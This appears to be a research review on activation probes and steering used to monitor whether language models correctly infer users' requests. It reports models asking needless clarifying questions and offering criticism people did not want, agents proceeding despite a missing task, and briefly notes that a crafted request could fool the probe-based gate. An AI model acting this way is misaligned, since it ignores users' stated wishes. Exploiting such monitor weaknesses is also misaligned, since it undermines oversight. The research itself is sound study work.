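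The steering results are stronger evidence that the neurons matter. The researchers took 500 ambiguous questions that each model had answered directly and pushed its activations toward abstention, meaning a refusal, a disclaimer or a request for clarification. On AmbigQA, pushing only the selected neurons made Llama abstain on 52% of the questions, Mistral on 18% and Gemma on 13%. Pushing every entry in the activation vector raised these rates to 63%, 69% and 54%, respectively.

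The direction of the push mattered too. When the models had initially abstained, pushing the selected neurons further toward abstention left at least 92% of those responses as abstentions. Pushing the neurons the other way turned 56% of Llama's abstentions on AmbigQA, 20% of Mistral's and 18% of Gemma's into direct answers. Random damage to the model probably wouldn't produce this difference between the two directions.

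But a neuron can affect whether a model answers without representing ambiguity. Massive activations are so important to these models that changing the dimensions where they occur could easily change behaviour. To choose the steering direction, the researchers took 100 ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained and 100 clear ones, averaged each question's hidden states over its tokens as before, and found the direction along which these averages varied most. If dimension 2070 varies a lot just because the questions have different lengths, that direction will point mostly along it, which could explain why a single neuron seemed so effective.

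The direction may also represent declining to answer rather than ambiguity. When asked who is currently prime minister of Iraq, Gemma gave a name before steering. After steering, it replied that it had no access to real-time information. The language model that judged the responses had instructions to accept such replies as abstentions, but this reply doesn't ask what the user meant. Applying the same steering to unambiguous questions would help distinguish the two explanations. If the models started declining those as well, the neurons would have more to do with refusing than with ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test.

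The length explanation itself would be easy to test:

- Train a classifier on nothing but the number of tokens and compare its accuracy with the probe's.
- Leave the first token out of the average, which should remove most of the length signal from dimension 2070.
- Lengthen ambiguous questions without making them clearer. If the teacher writes "Hello, could you please put these in alphabetical order for me when you have a moment", the request is just as ambiguous as before. A probe that now calls it clear is probably measuring length.

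### Ambiguous sentences of similar length

A different set of probes largely avoids the problem. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) started from sentences like "The man saw the woman with the telescope", in which either person may have the telescope. They then changed individual words, which barely changes the length. The sentence is still ambiguous if "telescope" becomes "binoculars". They labelled the version with "dress" clear because, although the grammar still allows both readings, people don't use a dress to see. They also read the activations at single tokens instead of averaging them.

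The researchers first asked four models of about 7 billion parameters whether the sentences were ambiguous. On the sentences with ambiguous grammar, average accuracy ranged from 36% (Mistral) to 53% (Gemma), and Gemma reached 53% by answering "yes" almost every time. They then trained linear probes on Llama 3 and Gemma, using 142 variants of the telescope sentence. At the last noun and the final punctuation mark, the probes were at least 90% accurate in most layers after the first few. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model's answer, they were 85 to 90% accurate from layer 12 onward.

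This resembles the third kind of failure, in which a model has the right information but doesn't act on it, and Karamolegkou and colleagues interpret it roughly that way. The comparison is uneven, though, because the probe results cover variants of one sentence while the prompting results cover variants of eight. The probes also learned from labelled examples that a sentence counts as clear if one reading is silly. The models were prompted to use general knowledge, but a model that classified the "dress" sentence as ambiguous may have been applying a stricter standard for clarity.

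The probes may also have found something narrower than ambiguity. A probe at the first verb was right 60 to 70% of the time, even though the model hasn't reached "telescope" or "dress" when it processes "saw". That probe must have relied on something else, such as an unequal number of ambiguous and clear sentences, or changes to early words that happened to go with one label. The 90% accuracy at the last noun should therefore be compared with 60 to 70%, not 50%.

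In this set of sentences, whether the last noun is something to look through largely predicts the label. A probe could score well by detecting optical instruments, and it might then flag "The man bought a telescope", which isn't ambiguous. The researchers are also concerned because variants of both kinds clustered around the original sentence in the models' activations. The telescope sentence is a textbook example, so the models may partly be recognising something they memorised.

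Researchers would have to show that the probes work on other sentences before using them in a monitor. A probe trained on sentences about telescopes would need to flag "I saw a dog in my pyjamas" as ambiguous, and ideally the teacher's "alphabetical order" too, without retraining. A stricter test would keep the wording of the final request the same and change only what comes before it.

### Where models resolve ambiguity

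If a model settles on one reading partway through its layers, a monitor that reads a later layer may not detect the alternative. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, studied this by training small six-layer GPT-2 models from scratch on recipes or children's stories in which invented words replaced some ordinary ones. "Structalade" replaced both "structure" and "marmalade", which makes it ambiguous. "Papango" replaced both "mango" and "papaya", which makes it a general term that doesn't specify which fruit is meant.

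The researchers then compared sentences such as "This is another structalade, like the other one" with versions that ended in "like the other marmalade". They measured how far the second version moved the model's activation toward that of an ordinary sentence about marmalade:

shift = ½ [cos(x₁, y₁) − cos(x₀, y₁) + cos(x₂, y₂) − cos(x₀, y₂)].

Here x₀ is the activation at the end of the neutral sentence, and x₁ and x₂ are the activations when the sentence points to the first and second meanings. The activations y₁ and y₂ come from neutral sentences with the ordinary words. A positive shift means the context moved the model toward the right meaning.

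For the ambiguous words, the shift appeared in the middle layers. The general words showed no shift in any layer, so the models seem to have left them unspecified. Regneri and colleagues point out that this may be partly because "mango" and "papaya" are so similar that the activations could shift only slightly. The shift for the ambiguous words is also hard to interpret, because the sentence that points to marmalade contains the word "marmalade". The sentence's activation might therefore move toward marmalade even if the model's interpretation of "structalade" stayed the same.

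The team also found that a measure of complexity in the models' MLP weights rose with the number of invented words, mainly in the middle layers. The effect was significant only for the recipe models, and the researchers call it preliminary.

The results fit the idea that an underspecified request may leave no competing readings for a monitor to find. However, they come from tests of invented nouns in tiny models, which are very different from requests to a chatbot.

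The layer numbers from these studies can't be compared directly. Zhang and colleagues' probes work before layer 5 of models with around 30 layers, well before the middle. These probes only have to detect that a question resembles others labelled ambiguous, while Regneri and colleagues looked for the layer where a model settles on a meaning. A model could easily represent that a phrase has two readings, or that a question is short, well before it selects a reading.

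### Ambiguous to people or to the model

Even a probe that passed every test above would be predicting whether people call a request ambiguous, which doesn't necessarily show whether the model is uncertain. For example, an annotator may label a question about "the All-Star game" ambiguous because several sports have one, while a model whose sports training data is mostly about basketball interprets it as a question about the NBA. A probe that flags the question as ambiguous would be correct, but the model may not be uncertain about what it means.

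INFOGAIN, one of the methods that Zhang and colleagues compared with their probes, comes closer to measuring the model's own uncertainty. It has the model rewrite a question with any missing details filled in, then checks how much more certain the model's word predictions are for the rewritten version. If the difference is large enough, it classifies the original as ambiguous. It matched the annotators' labels only 54 to 62% of the time.

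INFOGAIN scores well below the probe's 93%, but the two may be measuring different things. For Mistral on AmbigQA, the full probe's results differed from the labels on 6.7% of questions and INFOGAIN's on 40.5%, so the two methods must have differed from each other on at least a third. The model's uncertainty may have little to do with what people find ambiguous. INFOGAIN may also just be a crude measure, since uncertainty about the next word can come from the many ways of phrasing something as well as from doubt about its meaning.

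Both kinds of detector would be useful, but the first needs annotators' judgements as training labels, while the second needs the model's own probabilities.

The two probes could even give opposite results on the teacher's request if the model starts out strongly favouring first names. A probe trained on annotators' labels should flag the bare request as ambiguous, but stop flagging it once the teacher adds two lists sorted by surname. A probe trained on the model's own odds should do the reverse, because the added lists may bring the model to even odds between first names and surnames.

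## Models that represent the request correctly and act otherwise

Even a probe that perfectly reads how a model interprets a request can predict the reply only if the model acts on that interpretation. Two 2026 studies examined failures in which models apparently don't. In the first, models offered criticism to people who wanted only recognition. In the second, agents asked questions about requests that were already clear. In most of the models with these failures, a probe could read the right interpretation just before the wrong response. This fits the third of the four failures, in which a model infers the right task but doesn't act on it.

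### Unwanted criticism

Kwon wrote messages in which someone shares a thing they made. Each message ends with a neutral line such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the sentence before that line shows what the person wants. In one version they are proud of the object, and in another they would rather hear its flaws now. Kwon wrote one message of each kind for each of 60 objects, and worded each wish in eight different ways.

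A probe could succeed on such messages by learning that "proud" goes with one label and "flaws" with the other. Kwon therefore trained it on seven of the eight pairs of wordings, tested it on the eighth, and repeated this until every pair had been used for testing. Under the same procedure, a classifier that only counts words was right 48% of the time, about chance. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a probe on the last token before the reply was right 74% of the time at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24. Probes also reached 100% in five other models with up to 14 billion parameters.

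Only the messages asking for criticism contained an instruction ("be blunt"), so the probe might have been detecting instructions. Kwon tested this by giving the other messages an instruction too, such as a request to just celebrate. Probes in four models still peaked at 96 to 100%, though the word counter now reached 69%.

Accuracy was lower when the person never stated the wish. Someone who says the birdhouse is a birthday present for their mother probably wants appreciation, while someone putting it in a portfolio probably wants scrutiny. Probes distinguished the two wishes with 87 to 95% accuracy, compared with 65% for word counts. A birthday present is also a warmer subject than a portfolio, so Kwon wrote warm and neutral versions of both wishes. A probe trained on the warm messages classified 83% of the neutral ones correctly in Qwen-3B but 63% in Llama-3.1-8B, so the signal depends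 partly on the context.

When the wish for recognition was explicit, Qwen-3B honoured it only 65% of the time and offered feedback in the rest of its replies. The layer-24 probe classified every message correctly, including the ones that got unwanted feedback, so missing information can't explain the bad replies. Three of the six models had a clear gap between the probe's accuracy and how often their replies matched the request.

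| Model | Wish honoured by default | Wish honoured with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

These scores are based on a list of phrases that offer feedback, and three human raters broadly agreed with them on a sample of 60 replies. Model size doesn't explain the split, because Phi-3.5-mini did best and is one of the smallest models.

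The three models with the gap offered feedback to 68 to 80% of the people who asked for it and to 35 to 43% of those who didn't. People's wishes seem to have influenced the replies, but a general tendency to offer help seems to have sometimes overridden them.

To close the gap, Kwon steered the models towards recognition. The usual method, adding the difference between the average activations, failed at the layer where the probe was most accurate. Adding the probe's weights at layer 30 worked, but Kwon changed the direction and the layer together, so it's unclear which change mattered. An explicit instruction in the prompt did almost as well as steering (93%). A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the figure from 65% to 45%.

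Steering also made the models withhold criticism from people who had asked for it. In the two Qwen models with the gap, the share of these people who got feedback fell from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12%. Steering could have caused this by changing which wish the model acted on or by just suppressing feedback. Kwon prefers the first explanation because the steering direction is nearly orthogonal to one fitted to the feedback itself. That is weak evidence, since Opiełka and colleagues found that nearly orthogonal vectors can have similar effects.

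In Qwen-3B, steering also had only a slightly larger effect than the strongest of 48 random directions of the same length. Kwon counted how many more of 24 replies offered feedback when steering pushed towards criticism than when it pushed towards recognition. The difference was 14, compared with 13 for the strongest random direction. The steering results show that the models could give the right reply, but they are less convincing as evidence that the models had failed to use the particular representation the probe found.

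Results for other wishes were mixed. When people wanted to vent rather than get advice, Qwen-3B had a similar gap, which steering closed, while Llama already honoured most of these wishes. When people implied that they wanted support or practical help, probes were right 71 to 86% of the time, but steering had no more effect than steering in random directions.

### Needless questions

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studies ambiguous requests directly. Small agents receive a one-line instruction, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and a list of three items. Each agent must reply with either an action or a question. It should act if only one item fits the instruction and ask which is meant if more than one does.

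Each scenario has a twin with the same instruction but different items, so that one is clear and the other ambiguous. The researchers' software compared the two prompts and would not run if anything else differed. This largely avoids the question-length problem that makes the ambiguity neurons hard to interpret.

Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma 2 2B, OLMo-3-7B and Mistral-Nemo-12B responded to 84 to 90% of the clear requests with a question. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did so about 36% of the time. The researchers considered 13 model families but could use only these five, because the method requires models that sometimes ask and sometimes act when the request is clear. Of the other eight, three always asked, two almost never did, and three couldn't keep to the reply format.

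The researchers trained two probes per layer on activations from the last token before the reply. The belief probe predicts whether the request is ambiguous, and its training data includes both twins. The behaviour probe predicts whether the model will ask. Its training data includes only clear requests, some where the model asked and some where it acted.

Several controls guard against false success:

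- Twins always stay together in either the training set or the test set.
- Probes trained on shuffled labels should perform no better than chance.
- At the last token of the instruction, the model hasn't yet reached the items, so twins have identical activations. A belief probe that works there must be exploiting a bug.
- A classifier that sees only the prompt's content, such as its words and the position of the right item, shows how much one can predict without the activations.

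The last control did nearly as well as the behaviour probe on Qwen, so the probe's high accuracy is weak evidence. The researchers relied on interventions instead.

Suppose d is the behaviour probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the activation at the last token. The intervention replaces h with

h′ = h + (t − h·d)d,

which sets the component along d to t and leaves everything else alone. The milder version sets t to the average for requests on which the model acted. The stronger version overshoots by the same distance again. If the average is 6 when the model asks and 2 when it acts, the milder version sets the component to 2 and the stronger one sets it to −2. The researchers chose the layer on training examples, then measured how many needless questions in the test set became actions.

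| Model | Stronger version | Milder version | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | 20% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 95% | 16% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 75% | 0% |

The flip rates of 72 to 100% come from the stronger version, but the researchers tested random directions only with the milder one. It is therefore fairer to compare the milder version's flip rates of 12 to 75% with the zero for random directions. But the milder version hardly moves the activation along a random direction, because the two groups have nearly the same average there, so the experiment doesn't show what an equally large push in another direction would do.

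The behaviour probe's direction isn't always the best one either. The researchers also built a direction by contrasting instructions to always ask with instructions to never ask. With the milder version, this direction turned all 76 of Gemma's needless questions into actions, while the behaviour probe's direction turned only 9.

When the researchers let Qwen write full replies under the stronger intervention, 95% of the replies acted on the correct item. In Gemma, all 65 replies that changed to actions chose the correct item. A random choice among three items would be right about a third of the time. So the models evidently had enough information to work out which item was meant, but asked anyway. This is good evidence for the third kind of failure, and it doesn't depend on the belief probe.

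### Whether the models represented the request as clear

The belief probe gives a negative score to requests that look clear and a positive one to requests that look ambiguous. In Qwen, the average score was −2.22 when the model asked a needless question and −2.65 when it acted. In the four models that asked most often, the average score for needless questions was 65 to 84% as far from zero as the average for actions, but in Phi-4 it was 29% as far (−12 against −41). Zavattari and colleagues conclude that the first four represented the request as clear and asked anyway, while Phi-4 tended to ask when it was less certain.

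The models' behaviour supports this. Qwen asked for clarification on roughly 93% of ambiguous requests and 84% of clear ones, so ambiguity had little to do with its decision to ask. Phi-4 asked on nearly all of the ambiguous requests but only about a third of the clear ones.

But Phi-4 was uncertain only in a relative sense. Taken literally, its score of −12 gives a probability of ambiguity of about 0.0006%, while Qwen's −2.22 gives about 10%. By that measure, Phi-4 was far more certain that the request was clear when it asked than Qwen was when it acted. Each probe has its own scale, so a monitor would need to be calibrated separately for each model. Checking only the score's sign would miss Phi-4's uncertainty on a typical needless question.

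How the researchers trained the belief probe may also explain part of the contrast. The probe learns to label clear requests as clear, and the first four models asked needless questions about most of those requests. For these models, the probe therefore learned mainly from the kind of case it later scored, but in Phi-4 such cases were a minority. Only Phi-4 showed the second pattern, so it's hard to know how common that pattern is.

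The researchers also tested whether changing how Qwen and Gemma represent a request changes whether they ask a question or act. Making requests look more clearly unambiguous removed at most 1 of 74 needless questions in Qwen and none of 76 in Gemma. This isn't very surprising, because the models already represented those requests as unambiguous. In the more informative reverse test, the researchers took clear requests that the models had acted on and made them look ambiguous. Qwen then asked a question in none of 13 cases and Gemma in 1 of 12, though with samples this small, the true rates could be as high as 23% and 35%.

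Zavattari and colleagues found that changing the belief at the last token had almost no effect. They call the belief causally inert, but the model could have used the information at an earlier token.

Splitting Gemma's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder gave a similar result. Changing one group of features altered none of 78 decisions, even though the group included features labelled "user choices" and "unclear or undetermined", which look ideal for a monitor. Changing the ten features that best predicted a question altered seven of the decisions.

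In some settings, representations of ambiguity do affect a model's answers. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, subtracted average activations on clear rewrites from those on ambiguous sentences. They steered models with the difference while asking whether a sentence was ambiguous, and measured log P(Yes) − log P(No). Steering shifted this score more for ambiguous sentences than for their rewrites, though the effect was weak. In one example, it led a model to call a question about the "current Dalai Lama" slightly ambiguous.

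These results are compatible with those for Qwen and Gemma, because a model may use one representation when someone asks whether a request is ambiguous and another when it decides whether to ask a question. So a probe that affects the model's stated opinion of a request may be a poor predictor of what the model will do.

### The same gap in other decisions

Decisions about tool use show a similar separation. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) counted a tool such as a calculator as necessary if a model failed at least one of ten attempts without it. Four small Qwen and Llama models called a tool needlessly, or failed to call a necessary one, on 27 to 54% of arithmetic problems and 31 to 42% of factual questions. The researchers trained one probe to predict whether a tool was necessary and another to predict whether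 the model would call it. The two probes' directions were nearly orthogonal in the late layers at the last token.

Cheng and colleagues traced two models and found that in most errors the necessity probe was right, often with high confidence, but the model acted wrongly. This comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on the right answers and may combine cues that the model never combines itself. Some of the apparent knowledge may therefore come from the probe rather than the model. Still, when they forced tool calls to follow the probe, wrong decisions on new questions fell by 35 to 77%.

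In a more extreme case, *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that a direction that perfectly separated invented names from real ones barely changed whether models made up facts about them. Another direction did change this, but it detected invented names only weakly.

### Acting when two probes disagree

Zavattari and colleagues used the mismatch between belief and behaviour to correct the agent as it runs. Their gate checks both probes at the last token before the reply. It applies the intervention once, and only if the belief probe indicates that the request is clear and the behaviour probe indicates that the model is about to ask for clarification.

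In three runs of 200 new scenarios each, the gate cut Qwen's total failures from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. The model asked only 2 to 4 fewer useful questions, out of about 93. A simulated supervisor who watched part of each run had to step in 67, 65 and 72 times without any correction, and 9, 0 and 2 times with the gate. An instruction not to ask unnecessary questions backfired, and the supervisor had to step in 80, 66 and 82 times.

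On Gemma, the always-ask/never-ask direction worked better than the behaviour probe's direction when the same gate controlled both. The researchers conclude that the correction is selective because of the gate, and that the best direction to push depends on the model.

The gate introduced some errors. The number of ambiguous requests on which the model acted without asking rose from 8 to 11, from 6 to 8 and from 5 to 9. These cases made up roughly half of the remaining failures. They are more serious than needless questions, which take only a moment to answer, because shipping the wrong draft may be irreversible. The supervisor's score counts both kinds of error equally. Zavattari and colleagues also point out that a request written to fool the belief probe would make the gate force the model to act without asking.

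Training the correction into the weights gave inconsistent results. In Qwen, training only the layers around the effective site preserved most of the useful questions, while training every layer lost 11 to 14 of them per run. In Gemma, training only the layers around the site made the model act on all 100 ambiguous requests, while training every layer worked well. Neither of the two rules the researchers wrote in advance predicted which approach would work in other models.

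### Answering despite ambiguity

Chatbot users are probably more familiar with the opposite failure, in which the model should ask a clarifying question but doesn't. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could recognise ambiguous questions when asked to judge them but almost always answered them directly. The evidence from model internals is weaker for this failure than for needless questions.

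In *FinInteract*, Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) tested models on ambiguous questions about company filings. For example, "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" could refer to the whole company ($46.75 billion) or to its main group of apps ($62.87 billion). In the activations of four open Qwen models, the researchers found a direction separating such questions from versions with clarifying context. In the two larger models, a probe could tell whether the ambiguity concerned the part of the company or the definition of the figure. It was right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for always choosing the more common type. The researchers interpret the models' errors as mainly a failure to act on ambiguity that the models represent internally.

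They also acknowledge the main weaknesses. The clarified questions are longer, so the direction may detect added text, and the probe may detect financial terms that go with one type of ambiguity. They didn't test whether either signal affects the answer. The models' behaviour doesn't fit the interpretation perfectly either. One of the two, Qwen3-30B, asked at least one question in 72% of cases but rarely reached the intended answer. Often it asked but then failed to use the reply or to commit to any answer.

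Agents can also proceed after acknowledging that they lack the information they need. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) interrupted agents partway through a task and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The agents could ask for clarification, but GPT-5.6-Sol took an ordinary action in 81% of its responses in a household game, 37% in a science game and 95% in a simulated shop. Some responses from the tested models acknowledged that the task was missing and went ahead anyway. This evidence comes from written reasoning rather than activations, but it suggests that detecting a gap in a request doesn't reliably stop an agent.

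One remedy is to steer models towards asking questions. ClarifySAE, the method in *Steering Large Language Models Toward Clarification through Sparse Autoencoders*, selects features that are associated with clarification and also affect the model's output, then strengthens them as the model writes. On a set of ambiguous instructions called AmbiK, this raised the share of cases in which Gemma 2 9B asked for clarification from 61% to 95%. Task success rose from 6% to only 21%, so most tasks still failed even though the model nearly always asked. The higher rate of questions also doesn't show that the model had noticed the ambiguity, because steering that made it question every request would have the same effect on a test set of only ambiguous ones.

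*AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) measured that side effect in three models that answer questions about images. A question like "What is the man holding?" is ambiguous if the picture shows several men. On one dataset the models were supposed to ask which man was meant, and on the other to answer for each man. Steering alone had little effect in most cases. For example, it made Qwen3-VL ask clarifying questions for only 3% of ambiguous inputs, compared with 44% for an instruction alone and 92% for both together. But averaged over all models and both datasets, the combination also made the models treat 66% of clear inputs as ambiguous.

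They then added a gate that uses an ambiguity probe to steer towards the special response if the input looks ambiguous and away from it otherwise. This reduced the unwanted responses to 17%, but also lowered the wanted ones from 86% to 74%. The share of inputs that the models handled appropriately rose from 59% to 77%.

The remaining errors had different causes on the two datasets. On the dataset where the models had to ask a question, the probe was only 77% accurate, and most errors followed a wrong reading. On the one where they had to answer for each man, the probe was 94% accurate, and most errors happened despite a correct reading. Responses of the right type still often contained mistakes about the image, which is the fourth kind of failure.

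The probe read only Qwen3-VL's activations, and its predictions controlled the steering in all three models. The improvement in the other two therefore shows that a monitor can use readings from a different model, not that those two models represented the ambiguity themselves. Reading a different model may be convenient, but it doesn't reveal what the answering model inferred.

### What a monitor can conclude

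If the teacher writes "by surname" and a probe finds surname sorting in the activations, that isn't enough for the monitor to approve the reply. A monitor that relied on Kwon's layer-24 probe would have approved all of Qwen-3B's unwanted feedback. The monitor also needs to check what the model is about to do. For the register, it could simply compare the probabilities of "Zoe" and "Adam" as the first word. If the activations represent surname sorting but "Adam" is more likely, something has probably gone wrong between the inferred task and the answer.

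This comparison can't catch a model that has inferred that it should sort by first name and is about to do so, because the two readings agree. So the monitor still has to check the inferred task against what the teacher wrote.

A reading at the first word can also miss failures that come later in the reply. When Kwon steered Qwen-3B towards recognition, 3 of 24 replies offered feedback within the first 45 tokens, but 17 of 24 did when the replies ran to 100 tokens. The model first acknowledged the person's work, then went back to giving advice.

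A bad response doesn't prove that the model misunderstood the request. A developer who saw Qwen's needless questions might try to improve its ability to detect ambiguity, even though the belief probe suggests that it can already do this. That fix would make more sense for Phi-4.

Sometimes the fault is in the software around the model. Zavattari and colleagues set out to study agents that asked a reasonable question, received the answer and then asked again, which happened in 45 to 67% of episodes across three models. The software had left the agents' first question out of the next prompt. When the researchers put it back, the repeated questions disappeared in both models they retested.

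## From a probe score to a usable warning

A probe gives each request a score, but a monitor has to decide whether to interrupt the user. The usual method is to pick a threshold and raise an alarm when the score is above it. Two rates describe how well the alarm works. Sensitivity is the share of misunderstood requests that set it off, and the false alarm rate is the share of correctly understood requests that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

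### Most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a probe has a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. On a test set where the model misunderstands half of the requests, 90% of the alarms are correct. Ordinary requests are probably not split so evenly. If the model misunderstands 50 requests out of 1,000, the probe catches 45 of them but also flags 95 of the 950 that the model understood. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, about a third, are correct.

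| Misunderstood requests per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The probe's accuracy doesn't reflect this problem, because it is 90% in every row. With 50 misunderstood requests, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 95% accurate. In that row, catching every misunderstood request would raise the share of correct alarms only from 32% to 34%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 4.7% would raise it to 50%.

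The effect is even larger for a published detector. In *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on 720 questions about images, 540 of them ambiguous. It flagged 376 of the ambiguous questions (70%) and 46 of the 180 clear ones (26%), so 89% of its alarms were correct. If only 50 questions in 1,000 were ambiguous, the same rates would produce about 35 true alarms and 243 false ones, and only 13% would be correct. The researchers had chosen the threshold that maximised the difference between the two rates, which doesn't account for how common ambiguity is.

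It is unclear how often models misread ordinary requests, and the relevant rate depends on whether the alarm is meant to catch ambiguity or misreadings. Ambiguity can be very common. Of the 1,000 open-domain questions that *Knowing but Not Showing* sampled, annotators had labelled 575 ambiguous. An alarm for ambiguity would usually be right on such questions, but it would also interrupt users more than half the time. If the alarm is meant to catch misreadings, flagging an ambiguous request that the model interprets correctly is a false alarm.

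### Calibration at a different base rate

A probe can also report a probability, which is more useful than a bare alarm if it is calibrated. But a probability that is correct on a balanced test set is too high when misunderstandings are rare. To correct it, one can convert the probability to odds and multiply by the ratio of the real odds of a misunderstanding to the odds in the test set:

corrected odds = probe's odds × (real odds / test odds).

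On a test set where half the requests are misunderstood, a probe score of 0.9 means the odds are 9 to 1 that the model misunderstood the request. If only 50 in 1,000 real requests are misunderstood, the odds before seeing the score are 1 to 19 rather than 1 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 9 gives corrected odds of 9 to 19, or a 32% probability that the model misunderstood.

The correction requires an estimate of the real rate, which someone could get by checking a random sample of ordinary requests. The sample has to be fairly large. A sample of 400 would include only about 20 misunderstood requests, so it would give the false alarm rate to within about 3 percentage points, but the sensitivity only to within about 13.

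A probe can produce reasonably calibrated scores from a model's activations, at least on a narrow task. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), a probe's predictions roughly matched how often models solved maths problems, and the researchers used its score to decide when a model should ask a teacher a question. However, the probe predicted success, and a model can understand a problem but still fail to solve it.

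### Probes often transfer poorly

The base-rate correction assumes that a score means the same thing in use as in testing. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* by training more than 2,000 probes to predict whether answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B were correct. They scored each probe by discarding the answers it rated least reliable and measuring how much the average quality of the rest improved. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.

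On short answers from Llama, a probe on the middle layer scored 0.63 when its training and test questions came from the same dataset. It scored 0.46 when trained on a mixture of other datasets, and 0.26 when trained on only one other dataset for the same task. The probability that the model gave its own answer scored 0.57 without any training. Outside the training data, the only method that beat this was a hybrid that included the answer's probability, which scored 0.59. On long answers, the middle-layer probe fell from 0.32 to 0.12 or less.

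Some of the most important choices made little difference on familiar data. A probe on Llama's last layer scored 0.54 on the datasets it was trained on, not far behind the middle-layer probe. On tasks that neither probe had been trained on, the middle-layer probe scored 0.35 and the last-layer probe scored −0.14, which is worse than ranking the answers at random. New probes trained on each dataset worked, so the activations still contained the information, but its relationship to correctness had changed.

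*Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) also found poor transfer between question-answering datasets, using Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. But in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), probes transferred between coding benchmarks with only a modest loss in performance. Transfer may be easier when the new requests are of the same general kind as those the probe was trained on, which would help a coding assistant more than a general chatbot.

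All these probes predict whether an answer is right, so they are an imperfect guide to probes meant to detect misread requests. The ambiguity neurons that Zhang and colleagues found transferred between two datasets, but that may only reflect question length. Direct evidence on longer conversations is scarce. A probe generally has to be retrained for another model, because its weights refer to positions in one model's activations. An updated version of the same model should probably be treated as another model until someone has checked that the probe still works on it.

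### Asking the model

The simplest alternative to a probe is to ask the model whether the request is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing*, from May 2026, tested this on ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family. The models recognised 15 to 80% of the ambiguous questions and 32 to 94% of the clear ones. GPT-4o caught 80% of the ambiguous questions, the highest share, but also called 62% of the clear ones ambiguous. GPT-4 called only 6% of the clear questions ambiguous but missed 85% of the ambiguous ones. If half of the questions were ambiguous, none of the ten models would be right more than about 62% of the time.

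When the same models simply had to answer, they asked a clarifying question in only 0.2 to 4.9% of their responses to ambiguous questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest rate, but it asked slightly more often when the question was clear (5.4%). Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, although you can't tell from a passage which reading the user meant.

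The "not showing" half of the title is therefore much better supported than the "knowing" half. A model that calls most questions ambiguous will recognise most of the ambiguous ones without understanding much about ambiguity. GPT-4.1 called 52% of the disambiguated rewrites ambiguous, although each was supposed to have a single meaning. Some apparent false alarms may be reasonable, since annotators can miss a second reading. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be better at both knowing and showing.

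### Sampling several answers

A monitor can also have the model answer the same request several times and check whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy is a common measure of this. It groups the answers by meaning and computes

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If the teacher's model sorts by first name in all ten samples, H is 0. If it sorts by surname in five of them, H is 0.69.

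The measure has two weaknesses. A model that always chooses first names gives an entropy of 0 however ambiguous the request is, and a model that can't do the task gives varied answers even when the request is clear. Chen and colleagues found both problems in their detector, which also relies on disagreement between answers. Of the 164 ambiguous questions it missed, 154 depended on what a word or phrase referred to, and for 69 of those the model had given at most two different answers. Of its 46 false alarms, 22 were on questions that asked the model to count things.

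Rewording the request before each sample may expose hidden readings. Language models do this poorly because their rewrites of an ambiguous question tend to keep only one meaning. Chen and colleagues instead made small edits that require no understanding, such as swapping in a dictionary synonym, changing "Who's" to "Who is" or adding "Hey so" at the start. On one set of image questions, replacing these edits with a language model's paraphrases reduced the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.64.

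### Internal and output-based signals on the same requests

Chen and colleagues also tested a version of their detector that uses the model's internals. It finds the words that most affect the model's output, for example by computing gradients, and edits only those. The table gives the average AUROC over two sets of text questions and two sets of image questions, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

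| Models | Asking directly | Semantic entropy | Edits chosen without internals | Edits chosen with internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and InternVL3-8B | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Access to the internals made little difference, and none of the methods is good enough to run unattended. But this doesn't test probes, because the internals only determine which words to edit, and the score still comes from comparing answers.

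Zhang and colleagues compared probes with output-based methods on the same questions, and the probes easily outperformed them, with over 90% accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested several methods on questions from the same original collection, AmbigQA, and none had an AUROC above 0.63. Labelled training examples and differences in question length may explain part of this gap. Chen and colleagues also attached a Wikipedia passage to every question, which may have steered the model towards one reading.

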